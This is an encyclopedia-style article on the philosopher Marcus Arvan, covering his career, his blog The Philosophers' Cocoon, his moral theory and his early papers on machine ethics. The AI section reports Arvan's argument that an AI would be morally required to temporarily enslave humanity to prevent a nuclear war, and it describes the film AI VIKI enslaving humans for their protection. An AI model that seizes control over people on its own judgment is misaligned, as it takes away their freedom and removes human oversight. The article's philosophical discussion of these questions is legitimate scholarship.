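# Marcus Arvan: career, moral philosophy and writing on artificial intelligence

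## Training, the University of Tampa and The Philosophers' Cocoon

Marcus Arvan is a moral and political philosopher at the University of Tampa in Florida, where he is a full professor and chairs the philosophy and religion department. His three books came out between 2016 and 2025. Philosophers are likely to know him from The Philosophers' Cocoon, his blog about the early years of an academic career. Scientific American ran an opinion article by him on AI. The science news site Live Science and the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a British publisher of philosophy for a general audience, also list him among their authors.

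A few terms recur throughout Arvan's work. Normative ethics is the study of what people ought to do and why. Instrumental rationality means choosing effective means to one's own ends, and in his moral theory Arvan tries to derive moral principles from it. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act morally. Alignment is the closely related task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. Arvan's recent work on AI concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In this work he is sceptical about interpretability, research that examines an AI model's internal workings to try to establish what it has learned.

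### Education and appointments

Arvan told the philosopher Céline Leboeuf in *What is philosophy to you?* that he first studied philosophy in a summer class on philosophy and literature at Stanford, before his last year of high school. He received his B.A. from Tufts University in 1998. Daniel Dennett taught his introductory class there and, by Arvan's account, warned him about graduate school. He began graduate work at Syracuse University, then moved to the University of Arizona, where he received his Ph.D. in 2008 after about seven years. He nearly left without the degree. "I barely made it by the skin of my teeth," he said on a podcast that Jared Oliphint described in the newsletter *The Philosophy Career Guru*, adding that he had no other career in mind.

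Thomas Christiano directed Arvan's dissertation, *A Non-Ideal Theory of Justice* (2008), and Gerald Gaus and Michael Gill sat on the committee. The dissertation starts from a gap that the political philosopher John Rawls had acknowledged in his own theory, which described a fully just society but said little in general about how to reach one justly from an unjust starting point. Arvan's opening example supposes two routes to the same just end. One imposes mild to moderate burdens, such as daily inconvenience and public protests, for twenty years, while the other brings mass unemployment and poverty for only five. A theory that describes only the just end gives no basis for choosing between them.

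To fill the gap, Arvan adapts Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. His version yields the general principle that one should respond to injustice in whichever way would best satisfy the preferences people would have if they were all rational, adequately informed, broadly moral and in agreement about what full justice requires. Nobody can poll such people, so a second principle uses the aims of actual or hypothetical reform movements as a stand-in for their preferences. Arvan applies it to cases including the Montgomery bus boycott and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He spends a good part of a chapter answering the objection that real reform movements can be biased, ill-informed or immoral. Applying both principles to international affairs, he concludes that the international community should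 usually tolerate unjust societies that respect basic rights, and that it has duties to relieve severe poverty and pursue fair trade. He returned to the subject about a decade later in the article *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness*, where he thanked Christiano and Gaus for their early guidance.

Arvan was an assistant professor at Tampa when he founded the blog in the early 2010s. He was an associate professor by the time he wrote a guest post on the 2019–20 hiring season for Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. He became a full professor between February 2025 and June 2026. The notes to Selling Plato's *Episode 11* (2025), the podcast with Oliphint, listed him as an associate professor at the earlier date, and the University of Tampa's *Meet Marcus* profile listed him as a full professor at the later one.

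His courses there include introductory philosophy, ancient philosophy, business ethics, biomedical ethics, human rights and the morality of war. He has coached the university's Ethics Bowl and Bioethics Bowl teams, in contests where students argue over moral cases. He received the CAL Excellence in Teaching Award in 2017 and has also served as education director of the UN Association of Tampa Bay.

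### The Philosophers' Cocoon

Arvan announced the blog in *A Profession-Wide Invitation*, an open letter on a site for philosophers of mind. He wanted a forum "by and for" early-career philosophers (graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and entry-level faculty), though he invited senior people to contribute too. He suggested writing about getting through graduate school, publishing, and balancing work with family, and contributors could also post working papers and half-formed ideas. He said the blog was not meant to be his and that he hoped to serve mainly as moderator.

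In the letter, Arvan also promised to reject or remove anything that he or anyone else could reasonably find derogatory or threatening. Anyone who did not want to sign a post could email it to him, and he would publish it anonymously. Arvan would still know who wrote it, so writers had to place some trust in him. Even so, the arrangement gave a graduate student with a complaint about a department more protection than most of the profession did.

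He started the blog partly for personal reasons. In a post from his series *Mid-career reflections*, written a little over six years after the launch, he recalled being a struggling scholar with few friends or contacts in philosophy, which he blamed partly on his own bad choices. He wrote that he had been "sick of feeling isolated and alone" in a discipline that seemed to him to reward isolation. He had not expected anyone to read the blog, but by the time of that post it seemed to him to be widely read, and it had made him feel far less isolated.

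Other people also wrote for the blog. In *Public philosophy and related things*, Helen De Cruz, a philosopher who contributed regularly, lists several series that she organised or co-organised on the blog. One described working conditions for philosophers outside the English-speaking West, in countries including Nigeria, Ukraine, Peru and China. Another asked guest authors to explain how they write, and a third collected unusual teaching methods, including paper scavenger hunts and classroom meditation. "Once out of the Cocoon" addressed philosophers with secure jobs, in the hope that they would use their position to help others. De Cruz and Arvan also ran a mentoring project for job candidates who faced special challenges or had no mentor. Trevor Hedberg, another contributor, used the blog to collect odd job-interview questions, and Oliphint wrote a guest post on how hard a doctoral programme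 is on a family.

The blog also gave its name to an annual conference. Derek Green's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the third, held at the University of Tampa on 7 and 8 November 2015, where he gave one paper and commented on another. Green had finished his doctorate the year before and held a visiting post in Michigan, so he was part of the blog's intended audience.

Testimony and links suggest that the Cocoon became a familiar place to talk about jobs and publishing, but they don't show how many people read it. Arvan's employer calls the blog "widely trafficked", and Oliphint called it "a lifesaver" for a doctoral student trying to publish and find work. Daily Nous pointed its readers to Hedberg's post and featured a report by Arvan on the 2021 job market.

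For most of its life the blog was hosted on Typepad, a commercial blogging service, and it still had a Typepad address in February 2025. Later that year Leiter (2025), in *Blog service providers*, told readers of another long-running philosophy blog that Typepad would close on 30 September. The closure probably prompted the Cocoon's move to its own domain, which Arvan's profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, listed by June 2026.

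The same profile lists a companion project, New Work in Philosophy, which Arvan manages with Barry Maguire and Willa Saadat. In this Substack newsletter, philosophers present their recently published work in multimedia form. It helps people find work after publication, while the Cocoon deals mostly with how to get work published.

### "Jury theorems for peer review"

Peer review has been a topic on the Cocoon since at least 2015, when the blog carried a report by the philosopher Jason Stanley that leading journals had rejected four of his articles that later ranked among the most cited in the field's top journals. Arvan cites that post in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2025), which he wrote with the philosophers of science Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen. The three argue that open review by a crowd of readers would sort good papers from bad ones more reliably than review by journals.

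A first preprint of the article dates from 2019. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science accepted the article in January 2022 and published it in 2025. It builds on Heesen and Bright (2021), who weighed the case for abolishing review before publication and treated the sorting of papers by quality as a neutral factor. The new article counts that sorting as a reason for abolition.

Under the proposal, authors would post papers on a public server, as mathematicians and physicists already do on arXiv, and anyone could review and score them. Arvan and colleagues compare this system with journals only on how well each selects high-quality work, leaving aside other purposes of refereeing, such as improving a paper.

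Their argument needs the crowd to supply more reviews per paper than journals do, but it does not assume that academics would spend more time reviewing. When a journal rejects a paper, its referees' reports normally stay private, and the next journal starts again with new referees. If every review were public, readers would have more reviews of each paper for the same amount of labour. Their argument also depends on academics reviewing strangers' papers without an editor asking them to, and they admit that the evidence that mathematicians and physicists do this is "anecdotal at best".

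The mathematics comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with a right answer. If the members judge independently, and on average each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. As the group grows without limit, the probability of a correct majority approaches one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such theorems form the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to make correct decisions.

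To illustrate the size of the effect with an example that is not from the article, suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. With three judges, all are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with eleven, about 92%.

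Arvan and colleagues hold that anyone who trusts journal review has already accepted most of what the theorem requires, because refereeing makes sense only if there is some shared standard of quality for papers on a given topic and referees detect that quality better than chance. The theorem also requires independence, which the system's design has to provide.

Real referees do more than vote yes or no, so two further proofs cover numerical scores and the reasons behind them. In the first, each reviewer's score equals the paper's true quality on average but varies with the reviewer's quirks. The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single score, so two papers become less likely to be ranked in the wrong order as reviews accumulate. In the second, a paper has many features, such as how far it generalises from its findings, and each reviewer's view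 of the ideal combination is biased in some direction. As long as these biases have no common direction, they tend to cancel out as the number of reviewers grows.

The proposal also addresses the risk that organised groups might flood a paper with hostile or flattering reviews. It would still let anyone review, but would publish two averages side by side, one from recognised specialists and one from everybody, much as the film site Rotten Tomatoes separates critics from audiences. A large gap would be a sign that readers should judge the paper for themselves.

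A harder problem is that editors may choose better reviewers than a crowd would provide. Arvan and colleagues accept that clear evidence of this would defeat their main argument, leaving only a version that gives more weight to better reviewers, which requires knowing who they are. But they doubt that such evidence exists. Studies find that referees of the same paper agree very little, in one case barely more than by chance. In a well-known 1982 experiment, researchers resubmitted twelve articles to the psychology journals that had already published them. Nine reached referees, and the journals rejected eight of those without recognising them, often citing serious flaws in method.

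These findings weaken the case for the crowd as well as for journals. If trained referees are barely better than chance, there is little reason to expect casual readers to do much better, and at that level of accuracy the theorem implies only small gains from adding judges. When each judge is right 51% of the time, going from three judges to five raises the majority's accuracy from 51.5% to about 51.9%. Large gains would require much larger crowds or more competent readers.

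Reviewers' independence is also in doubt, because those who can read one another's verdicts may follow the first. The authors cite studies in which academics tried to predict whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants can see what others think, did at least as well as private surveys. That is encouraging, but prediction markets pay people for being right, which a review site would not do.

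Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, models a counterexample in which established researchers favour work that agrees with their own, and the probability that a truly revolutionary idea gets published tends to zero as the number of reviewers increases. Condorcet's arithmetic shows why this can happen. If each reader has a 40% chance of judging such a paper correctly, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%. Arvan and colleagues discuss conservative bias, but they expect it to be strongest among the accomplished specialists whom editors pick, and weaker in a general readership. That may well be true of ordinary papers, but when a paper contradicts what most of a field believes, the whole readership may share the bias, in which case adding readers will not cancel it.

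The authors would rather test the system than settle its details by argument. They suggest that a public repository try it in a single subfield for six months or longer, with randomly chosen manuscripts open to recognised experts and everyone else. Over the following one to three years, researchers could check whether the highly rated papers had more influence than the others.

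## Moral and political philosophy: three books, 2016 to 2025

Arvan published two papers in 2012 that point towards his first book. *Reconceptualizing Human Rights* distinguishes rights that can justify coercion by other countries from rights that justify coercion only within a state. *Unifying the Categorical Imperative* argues that Immanuel Kant's different formulas for his basic moral principle are identical, though many readers treat them as separate and possibly conflicting tests. The book defends a principle with a similar structure, but it tries to derive moral requirements from what people want, whereas Kant thought they hold regardless of what anyone wants.

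### *Rightness as Fairness* (2016)

Arvan opens *Rightness as Fairness* (2016) by arguing that moral philosophers have no reliable way to tell what is true about morality from what merely seems true to some of them. He therefore adapts seven principles from the sciences for choosing between theories. A moral theory should start from observations that nearly everyone accepts (Firm Foundations) and be consistent with itself and with other known facts (Internal and External Coherence). It should also explain what people observe (Explanatory Power), connect phenomena that seem separate (Unity), assume little (Parsimony) and help solve problems (Fruitfulness).

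Arvan gives the most weight to Firm Foundations. He argues that moral realism, intuitionism and other leading approaches fail this test because they rest on contested claims, while instrumental rationality passes because almost everyone accepts it as a standard for action.

That standard concerns only means, so much depends on which wants Arvan starts from. He starts from the wish, which he thinks nearly everyone has at times, to know one's future interests before acting and so be sure of having no regrets. People may want this before marrying, buying a house or telling a serious lie. Knowing the odds does not satisfy them, but nobody can know more than that, because people change, have transformative experiences and make free choices. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves.

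He illustrates it with a tempted shoplifter, an example he repeats in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2018). A person waiting in line at a shop thinks about stealing something while the manager is looking elsewhere and the security camera seems to be off. A person who considers only the likely outcome may well steal. In Arvan's account, a person who resists does so out of worry about what is merely possible. The manager might turn round, the camera might be on, another customer might be watching through the window, or guilt might set in later.

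This differs from an ordinary expected-value calculation, which can favor theft. Suppose, for example, that the item is worth $20 to the shopper, getting caught would be as bad as losing $1,000, and the chance of getting caught is 1%. The expected value of stealing is then 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = $9.80, while leaving the item alone is worth nothing. Stealing has the higher expected value until the chance of getting caught reaches about 2%. Arvan accepts that immoral acts can be likely to turn out well, but favorable odds can't give a shopper certainty of having no regrets.

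Arvan responds that people can choose some of their future interests even though they cannot predict them all. He calls interests voluntary if a person can choose them, involuntary if they arise without choice, as anger often does, and semi-voluntary if a person can alter them within limits and with some difficulty. A present self can act on interests that every possible future self could share, and the future self can then choose to keep to that arrangement. The philosopher François Jaquet illustrates this in *Review of Rightness as Fairness, by Marcus Arvan* (2018). If all your possible future selves should agree on wanting to be a philosopher, you and your actual future self should both adopt that aim, and you then know one thing you will want. In the shop example, a self who would have escaped detection can decide to be content without the item, though a self with a criminal record may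 find it much harder to be content with having one.

Arvan calls the resulting principle the Categorical-Instrumental Imperative, and it makes three demands:

- In every relevant action, aim for its own sake to satisfy as well as possible the interests that your present self and all your possible future selves could agree on. The agreement must be instrumentally rational for each of them, given their other interests and their shared awareness of the problem.
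- Treat an action as relevant if those same selves could rationally agree to treat it that way.
- When the future comes, choose to stand by having acted as you did.

### From regret to fairness

So far the principle concerns only how a person treats themselves. It extends to other people because a future self may come to care about them. St Augustine, for example, turned away from a selfish life, and someone who chooses fame over love might become a narcissist in one possible future and considerate in another. An agreement among all of a person's possible selves must therefore be acceptable to both the selfish and the altruistic ones, including a self who cares equally about every sentient being. Arvan concludes that being fair to all of one's possible selves amounts to being fair to everyone they might care about, including animals.

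Arvan restates the principle in ways that parallel Kant's formulas. Where Kant asks people to act on maxims they could will as universal laws, Arvan asks them to act in ways that all of their possible selves could accept. Kant's requirement to treat humanity as an end in itself becomes a requirement to respect the interests of all sentient beings. Kant also asks people to act on principles that would unite the ends of all rational beings, and Arvan asks for conduct that all sentient beings could agree on if they set aside their differences.

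Arvan uses Rawls's original position, the thought experiment behind his dissertation, to work out what they would agree on. In his version, the "Moral Original Position", people assume that their interests could be those of any human or other sentient being, and they may not base their choices on which possibilities are more likely. Rawls's parties choose principles for the main institutions of a single society and assume that everyone will comply. Arvan drops both restrictions and assumes only that the person deliberating will follow the result, whatever others do.

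Behind this veil, people do not know what they will want, but they know that anyone who wants something has reason to want nothing to stop them from getting it. Arvan calls all such obstacles coercion, a much broader use of the word than usual. If someone wants ice cream, a thief, a lie about what is in the freezer and a hot sun can all be coercive. Tackling a person who is about to step onto a collapsing bridge is also coercion, but it serves that person's stronger wish to live. Sentient beings also have reason to want help with goals that they cannot best reach alone. These two interests, and the conflicts and costs that they create, lead to the Four Principles of Fairness:

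- **Negative Fairness:** take it as an ideal, leaving costs aside, to avoid and minimise every form of coercion for all sentient beings.
- **Positive Fairness:** take it as an ideal, leaving costs aside, to help all sentient beings achieve what they want help with and cannot best achieve alone.
- **Fair Negotiation:** negotiate how to apply the other principles once costs count, and which actions are morally relevant at all. Everyone affected should have equal bargaining power, as far as possible. Where real negotiation is impossible, as with animals, estimate what a fair one would produce.
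- **Virtues of Fairness:** develop and express a stable character that acts on the other three principles.

Arvan argues that people should pursue all four ideals for their own sake. In his theory, a morally relevant action is right if it aims at these ideals, at least tacitly, and conforms to the outcome of fair negotiation. He therefore thinks that argument alone can seldom settle a moral problem, and that people partly create the answer by negotiating. They can rely on probabilities, as real people have to, and can agree to give some priority to friends and family. They can also negotiate how demanding morality should be.

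The step from regret to fairness is less secure than it appears in this summary. The shopkeeper's losses count only as far as some possible future self minds them, and a self who pities the shopkeeper is still not the shopkeeper. In the 2016 version, Arvan closes this gap by asking people to suppose that their interests could be identical to anyone's. He later asks them to suppose that their interests could lie anywhere between egoism and concern for all. This is easier to believe, but it leaves out spite. People can come to hate their neighbours, so a future self who wants a neighbour to suffer is as possible as one who wants the neighbour to thrive.

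Arvan could reply that the selves should give up hatred because conflicting aims make it harder for all of them to succeed. But giving up concern for the neighbour would also remove the conflict. He needs some further reason to favour concern, and his second book offers a practical one, which is that people tend to retaliate against those who mistreat them.

### *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality* (2020)

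In the first book, Arvan claimed that virtually everyone sometimes wants to know their future interests. *Neurofunctional Prudence and Morality* (Arvan, 2020) makes the narrower claim that prudent people typically do, and explains how they come to feel that way. Children and adolescents risk lying or stealing, and sometimes suffer punishment or guilt. From their own mistakes and other people's, most learn to treat immoral acts as never worth the risk of severe regret. They also come to believe that moral conduct benefits them more over a lifetime, even when it seems not to. Arvan calls this attitude "moral risk-aversion". People who have it still pursue their own goals, but only by means they regard as moral.

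Arvan also argues in the book that because a whole life is so uncertain, prudence favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. On the earlier figures, a thief who gets caught is $1,000 worse off than if they had left the item alone, while an honest shopper who would have escaped detection is only $20 worse off than if they had stolen it, so the rule favours honesty however small the risk of getting caught.

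The decision rule does not always favour moral behaviour. A trader who could avoid ruin by a small fraud might have more to regret from staying honest. Arvan argues that prudent people learn to treat the worst regret from immoral behaviour as always the greater one, so his argument relies on this learned attitude to decide the hard cases.

Arvan links these attitudes to mental time-travel, the human capacity to simulate possible pasts and futures. The 2018 article collects much of the evidence. Psychopaths seem to care little about their own past or future and show deficits in brain regions involved in mental time-travel. Adolescents, who often fail to think through consequences, have not finished developing those regions. Prompting people to think about their futures has led them to save more money and made them less inclined to lie, cheat or sell stolen goods. When experimenters used magnetic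 stimulation to inhibit mental time-travel, both prudent and moral decision-making got worse. A review of brain-imaging studies found that moral tasks involve regions associated with delaying rewards, understanding other people's perspectives, and fear.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the comparisons between groups, because psychopaths and adolescents differ from other people in many ways. Even so, Jaquet argues that such findings fit the view that prudence and morality are separate. Both depend on consequences, so people who ignore consequences will do badly at both. The studies make it plausible that foresight helps people behave morally, but they give little support to the more specific idea that people look for terms that all their possible future selves could accept.

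In *Morality as an Evolutionary Exaptation* (2021), Arvan extends the account to evolution. The dominant theory holds that moral thinking is an adaptation that evolved to help people cooperate. Arvan argues that it is probably an exaptation, a later use of capacities that evolved for other purposes. Individuals learn to think morally, much as they learn to ride a bicycle or read sheet music, in response to norms that earlier generations developed and passed on. This fits his picture of adolescents who learn from regret. The two theories are closer than they may seem, since Arvan says only that many of the underlying capacities evolved for reasons unrelated to cooperation. If others, such as taking another person's perspective, spread partly because they helped groups cooperate, each theory would be partly right.

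### Objections and replies

Several reviewers of the first book asked why a rational person should try to satisfy every possible future self, including very unlikely ones. Arvan attributes versions of this worry to the reviewers Moore and Spencer. Spencer also doubted that so many different selves could agree on anything.

One of Arvan's answers in the 2016 book is that the problem arises only for people who do not want to bet. But even they might sensibly settle for the best odds if they cannot have certainty. Arvan admits that the agreement solves the problem only in part, because the present self can only predict whether the future self will choose to honour it.

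Arvan's other answer in the book is that a person has infinitely many possible future selves, all of whom could endorse moral conduct, so its expected value is infinitely higher than that of immoral conduct. This does not follow from the number of selves alone. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and honesty would be worth $20 to each, then the expected value of honesty is $20, even with infinitely many selves.

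Richard Dees, another reviewer, objected that Arvan had to show that moral action has the higher expected value over the long term. In the second book, Arvan concedes that he cannot prove this, and he no longer relies on infinity. He argues instead that people who refuse to gamble on immoral acts typically do better over a lifetime. This is a better argument, and it gives the shopper a reason not to calculate the odds in the shop, much as a driver may do well to wear a seat belt without estimating the risk of each trip. But it justifies concern for unlikely selves by the likely results of a general policy. A rival policy would be to behave well except when detection is almost impossible. The argument about possible selves does not settle whether people can follow that policy without growing careless, which is a psychological question.

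To show how wrongdoing turns out, Arvan points to criminals who go to prison, to dictators such as Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi, and to people who lost their careers over sexual misconduct many years earlier. These examples leave out people whose wrongdoing never came to light, so they probably make immorality look riskier than it is.

This matters most for someone who feels no worry about future regret. In the first book, Arvan could say little to such a person except that he doubted there were many like them. He now accepts that there may be people for whom acting morally is not rational. His possible exceptions include powerful people who never suffer for their crimes and people who routinely get away with small offences, such as cutting in line. He finds the possibility disturbing but thinks it should be taken seriously, and he adds that no moral theory has clearly shown morality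 to be rational for everyone.

Arvan can still call these people's actions unfair, but on his theory they may have no reason to stop. He made a similar argument in a 2025 paper on the philosopher Michael Huemer, who had offered a proof that some moral reasons do not depend on anyone's desires. Huemer assumed that nobody would gain a reason to torture babies by learning that it is not objectively wrong. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Arvan replies that people with sadistic desires would gain one.

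Jaquet grants most of the derivation and asks why its result counts as morality. He finds "nothing moral to the Moral Original Position" apart from its name. Showing that accepting some principles is in people's interest does not show that the principles are true, and Jaquet thinks Arvan has at best given people non-moral reasons to do what others generally consider good.

Arvan replies that the thought experiment requires impartial concern for all sentient beings, which many philosophers treat as a defining feature of morality. Jaquet had anticipated this answer. Many philosophers think a principle is moral because of the special kind of reason it provides, whatever its content, so Arvan's reply relies on a contested claim and falls short of his own standard of Firm Foundations. Arvan also argues that his theory explains the evidence better than its rivals, and that this justifies redefining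 morality in terms of prudence. If the theory does explain more, that would be a good reason to adopt the new definition, but it would not show that morality as most people understand it already had a basis in self-interest.

Dees's remaining objections led to the largest change in the theory. He pointed out that nobody can arrange equal bargaining power without already knowing what equality requires, which is often what is in dispute, as in arguments about abortion. Without moral rules to limit it, real negotiation may favour the strong. Arvan agrees that his theory was incomplete. He notes that people's views on such questions can change unexpectedly, as when a politician who opposed gay marriage learns that their child is gay. A prudent person would therefore want a fair procedure for settling disputes about fairness.

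Arvan finds that procedure in a series of original positions. One covers the whole world, others cover particular societies and perhaps relations between states, and he uses further versions to work out what fairness requires when injustice already exists. This partly answers Dees's objection, but it relies on hypothetical agreement to settle much of what the first book had left to real negotiation.

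### Political philosophy

*Rightness as Fairness* also aimed to reconcile rival political traditions. In his account, Arvan connects Negative Fairness with a libertarian ideal, Positive Fairness with an egalitarian one, and Fair Negotiation with a communitarian concern for the costs and benefits to particular people and communities. He argues that each tradition is partly right and that societies have to keep negotiating the balance between them.

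His later work defends Rawls against critics on the left, who objected that Rawls said too little about race and the family. In *Allies Against Oppression* (2023), Arvan argues that Rawlsian liberalism supports the central commitments of intersectional feminism, which studies how sexism combines with other forms of disadvantage. He argues the same for critical race theory, which studies how laws and institutions sustain racial inequality, and uses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's essay "Five Faces of Oppression" to illustrate how these views agree. In a 2024 paper applying Rawls to American schools, he argues that unequal public funding is unjust and that tax-exempt groups that raise extra money for particular schools generally make the injustice worse.

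His third book, *Why It's OK to Be a Moderate* (2025), defends moderates, whom both conservatives and progressives tend to criticise. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Arvan argues that radicals of the far right and far left caused many of history's worst evils, and that growing conflict between conservatives and progressives is undermining democracy. He also credits many admired reforms to moderates and radicals working together. If that is right, a society of moderates alone might have achieved less, so the history does not show that everyone should be a moderate. But in the title, Arvan claims only that being a moderate is acceptable, and the moderates' part in those reforms is enough to support that.

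## The first papers on AI, 2018 to 2022

Arvan's first paper on AI applies his moral theory to machines. He had argued in *Rightness as Fairness* that people act morally because they worry about what they might later regret, and in 2018 he proposed giving AI the same worry. By 2022 he doubted that anyone knew how to build a safe moral machine.

### Two routes to AI

In the 2018 article, Arvan justifies studying AI on the grounds that it is advancing quickly and that machine-learning programs are notoriously hard to understand. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), he adds that progress in language models may lead to AI with humanlike general abilities in the foreseeable future. These reasons could apply to anyone, so they explain little about how he came to the subject. He told Leboeuf that philosophy should have an impact outside universities and that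 he tries to learn from new technologies, among other things, but he did not explain why he turned to AI.

His publications suggest that he came to AI by two routes. The clearer one is his moral theory, since much of the 2018 article summarises his first book and then applies it to machine ethics.

Arvan also came to AI through metaphysics. In *A New Theory of Free Will* (2013), he argued that several hypotheses in physics and philosophy together imply that the world works much like an online multiplayer game, with consciousness choosing from outside which course of events to experience. In a 2014 follow-up, he argued that such a simulation would reproduce the strange features of quantum mechanics. In a later paper on simulated worlds, he and Micah Summers argued that the case that we live in a simulation depends on the nature of consciousness. Arvan cites that paper in *Panpsychism and AI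 Consciousness* (2022), which he wrote with Corey Maley, a philosopher at the University of Kansas.

His professional profiles changed as this work appeared. A PhilPapers profile from around the time of the second book lists ethics, political philosophy, cognitive science and metaphysics. A more recent University of Tampa profile lists the philosophy of mind and AI alongside moral and political theory.

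### The moral-semantic trilemma

The journal *AI & Society* published Arvan's article online in 2018 and in print in 2023. The article starts from the fact that a machine needs some interpretation of "harm" to follow a rule against harming people. Arvan argues that programmers have three ways to supply one, and that each can lead to behaviour that most people would find immoral. He calls this the moral-semantic trilemma. Several of his examples come from the 2004 film *I, Robot*, whose robots must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

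Programmers could fix a strict meaning in advance. In the film, a robot at a car crash rescues a detective instead of a child because his chance of survival is slightly higher, and it ignores his shouts to save the girl. Arvan thinks a better principle would not help if its meaning stayed rigid. If programmers cautiously interpreted Kant's demand to treat people as ends as a ban on ever starting physical force, the machine could not drag someone away from an unsafe bridge. Programmers could add exceptions, but people disagree about what the exceptions are.

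Programmers could instead let the machine choose between meanings. VIKI, the computer that controls the film's robots, concludes that leaving people free counts as allowing harm, because free people harm one another through crime and war. It orders the robots to enslave humans to protect them. Arvan argues against programming machines to rule out this interpretation, using a variation on the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a nuclear war will kill everyone on Earth unless an AI temporarily enslaves humanity. He believes the AI would be morally required to do it, and a machine that could not consider the idea would let everyone die.

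The remaining option is for the machine to learn moral terms by observing people. It will also learn from their bad behaviour, and if it can predict and plan better than they can, it may behave worse than they do. Arvan's real-world example is a Microsoft chatbot that learned within a day to make racist and genocidal statements. A reviewer objected that users had deliberately fed the chatbot bad material, and that it was learning to use language, not to behave morally. Arvan answers that training on bad data and learning the wrong thing are precisely the risks of this method.

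### GenEth

Arvan applies the trilemma to GenEth, a program that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described in 2014. GenEth gives each action a set of numbers that record how far it satisfies or violates duties such as preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Ethicists judge which of two actions is better in sample cases, and the program infers a rule that fits their judgements and covers new cases. On 24 multiple-choice questions, GenEth's answers matched those of five ethicists 88% of the time, and the Andersons concluded that it had passed an "Ethical Turing Test".

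Arvan objects that a rate of agreement does not show how bad the disagreements are. VIKI, the AI in the film *I, Robot*, also agrees with people nearly all the time before deciding to enslave them. The questions were also easy. One was whether the car should take control to avoid a bale of hay.

In his harder case, two families who are old friends are driving side by side to a holiday. The first family's car, which GenEth controls, brakes to avoid the vehicle in front. Behind it, a driver staring at a phone is about to cause a ten-car pileup that could kill six people. GenEth can prevent the pileup by steering into the other family's car, which would kill their three children. Arvan expects it to do so, because it gives no weight to friendship or to the distracted driver's negligence. If programmers let it reinterpret its duties, it might treat distracted drivers as having given up their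 right to protection, and start steering into them to prevent accidents.

GenEth might not hit the family. As Arvan describes the program, it scores whether an action prevents harm but does not obviously count deaths, and one clause of its driving rule favours keeping the car in lane. But he is right that the program cannot represent friendship or negligence, so if it did spare the children, it would not be for those reasons.

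### Machines that negotiate

Arvan thinks people avoid the trilemma through mental time-travel. They imagine how others might react to what they do and how they might come to regret it. On his theory, this leads them to the Four Principles of Fairness, and they then settle what moral terms mean in six steps:

1. Estimate who generally acts on the Four Principles.
2. Treat those people as the moral community.
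3. Find the range of meanings that this community accepts for a moral term, correcting for unfair differences in bargaining power. The edges of the range are vague.
4. Choose the meaning, within or near that range, that best suits the situation.
5. Respond to the community's reactions.
6. Through the final choice, add one more example to the community's changing standards.

In Arvan's example, a woman named Sally believes that abortion ends a pregnancy and is not murder. She has an abortion, later regrets it and comes to think of abortion as murder. Her change of mind slightly shifts the balance of opinion in her community.

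Arvan proposes programming AI with the same capacities and motives. VIKI would then have foreseen people's horror and dropped its plan. A car would take control to avoid the hay, because nearly everyone agrees it should, but it would probably leave the driver in charge in the two-families case, where people disagree. If more people came to favour saving the larger number, the car's behaviour would change accordingly. Arvan excludes racists from the moral community because they aim to coerce others, so unlike the chatbot, the AI would not learn from them.

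Arvan also expects such AI to make better moral choices than people do, by people's own standards. Chess programs already predict the results of moves more reliably than human players do, and he thinks AI would likewise predict the results of its actions more reliably than people. It would therefore depart less often from norms that the community has fairly negotiated.

Other researchers have also looked to social agreement. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tan Zhi-Xuan suggests that AI systems should meet the minimum moral standards that society would demand before letting them operate. This is a weaker requirement than Arvan's, because a system could meet it without having anything like a conscience.

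Arvan considers the objection that an AI would have to interpret "coercion" and "negotiation" too. He replies that an AI with human-like mental time-travel would interpret them as people do. But the AI has to identify the moral community before it can learn what its members mean by those words. In the dispute over abortion, each side may accuse the other of coercion, so the AI would need its own view of coercion to decide whose opinions count.

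The nuclear case is also a problem for his proposal. He wants an AI to treat radical interpretations as too risky, and such an AI might let the war happen. An AI that gave more weight to extinction than to public anger might take control instead. The six steps do not settle which of these the AI should do.

Foresight alone would not make AI better than people either. It helps a chess program because the program is already designed to win. An AI that foresaw every consequence of wrongdoing would avoid it only if it wanted to avoid those consequences, and a very powerful AI might have little to fear from people's reactions. The difference in power between AI and people became Arvan's main concern in 2022.

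### Three kinds of moral machine

The 2022 paper, published in the journal *Humana.Mente*, is about AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Arvan distinguishes three kinds of "artificial moral agent", a label he uses without deciding whether such machines would really be moral agents:

- Inhuman agents learn or follow moral rules without understanding them as people do.
- Better-Human agents understand morality somewhat as people do, but without certain human faults, such as selfishness.
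- Human-Like agents have a moral psychology broadly like a person's.

His main example of an Inhuman agent comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes AI with the sole aim of satisfying people's preferences about their future lives. The AI would be uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from human behaviour. Arvan objects that this behaviour is conflicting evidence of what people prefer, since they wage war and also fight to prevent it. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, writing that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause catastrophe as easily as prevent it.

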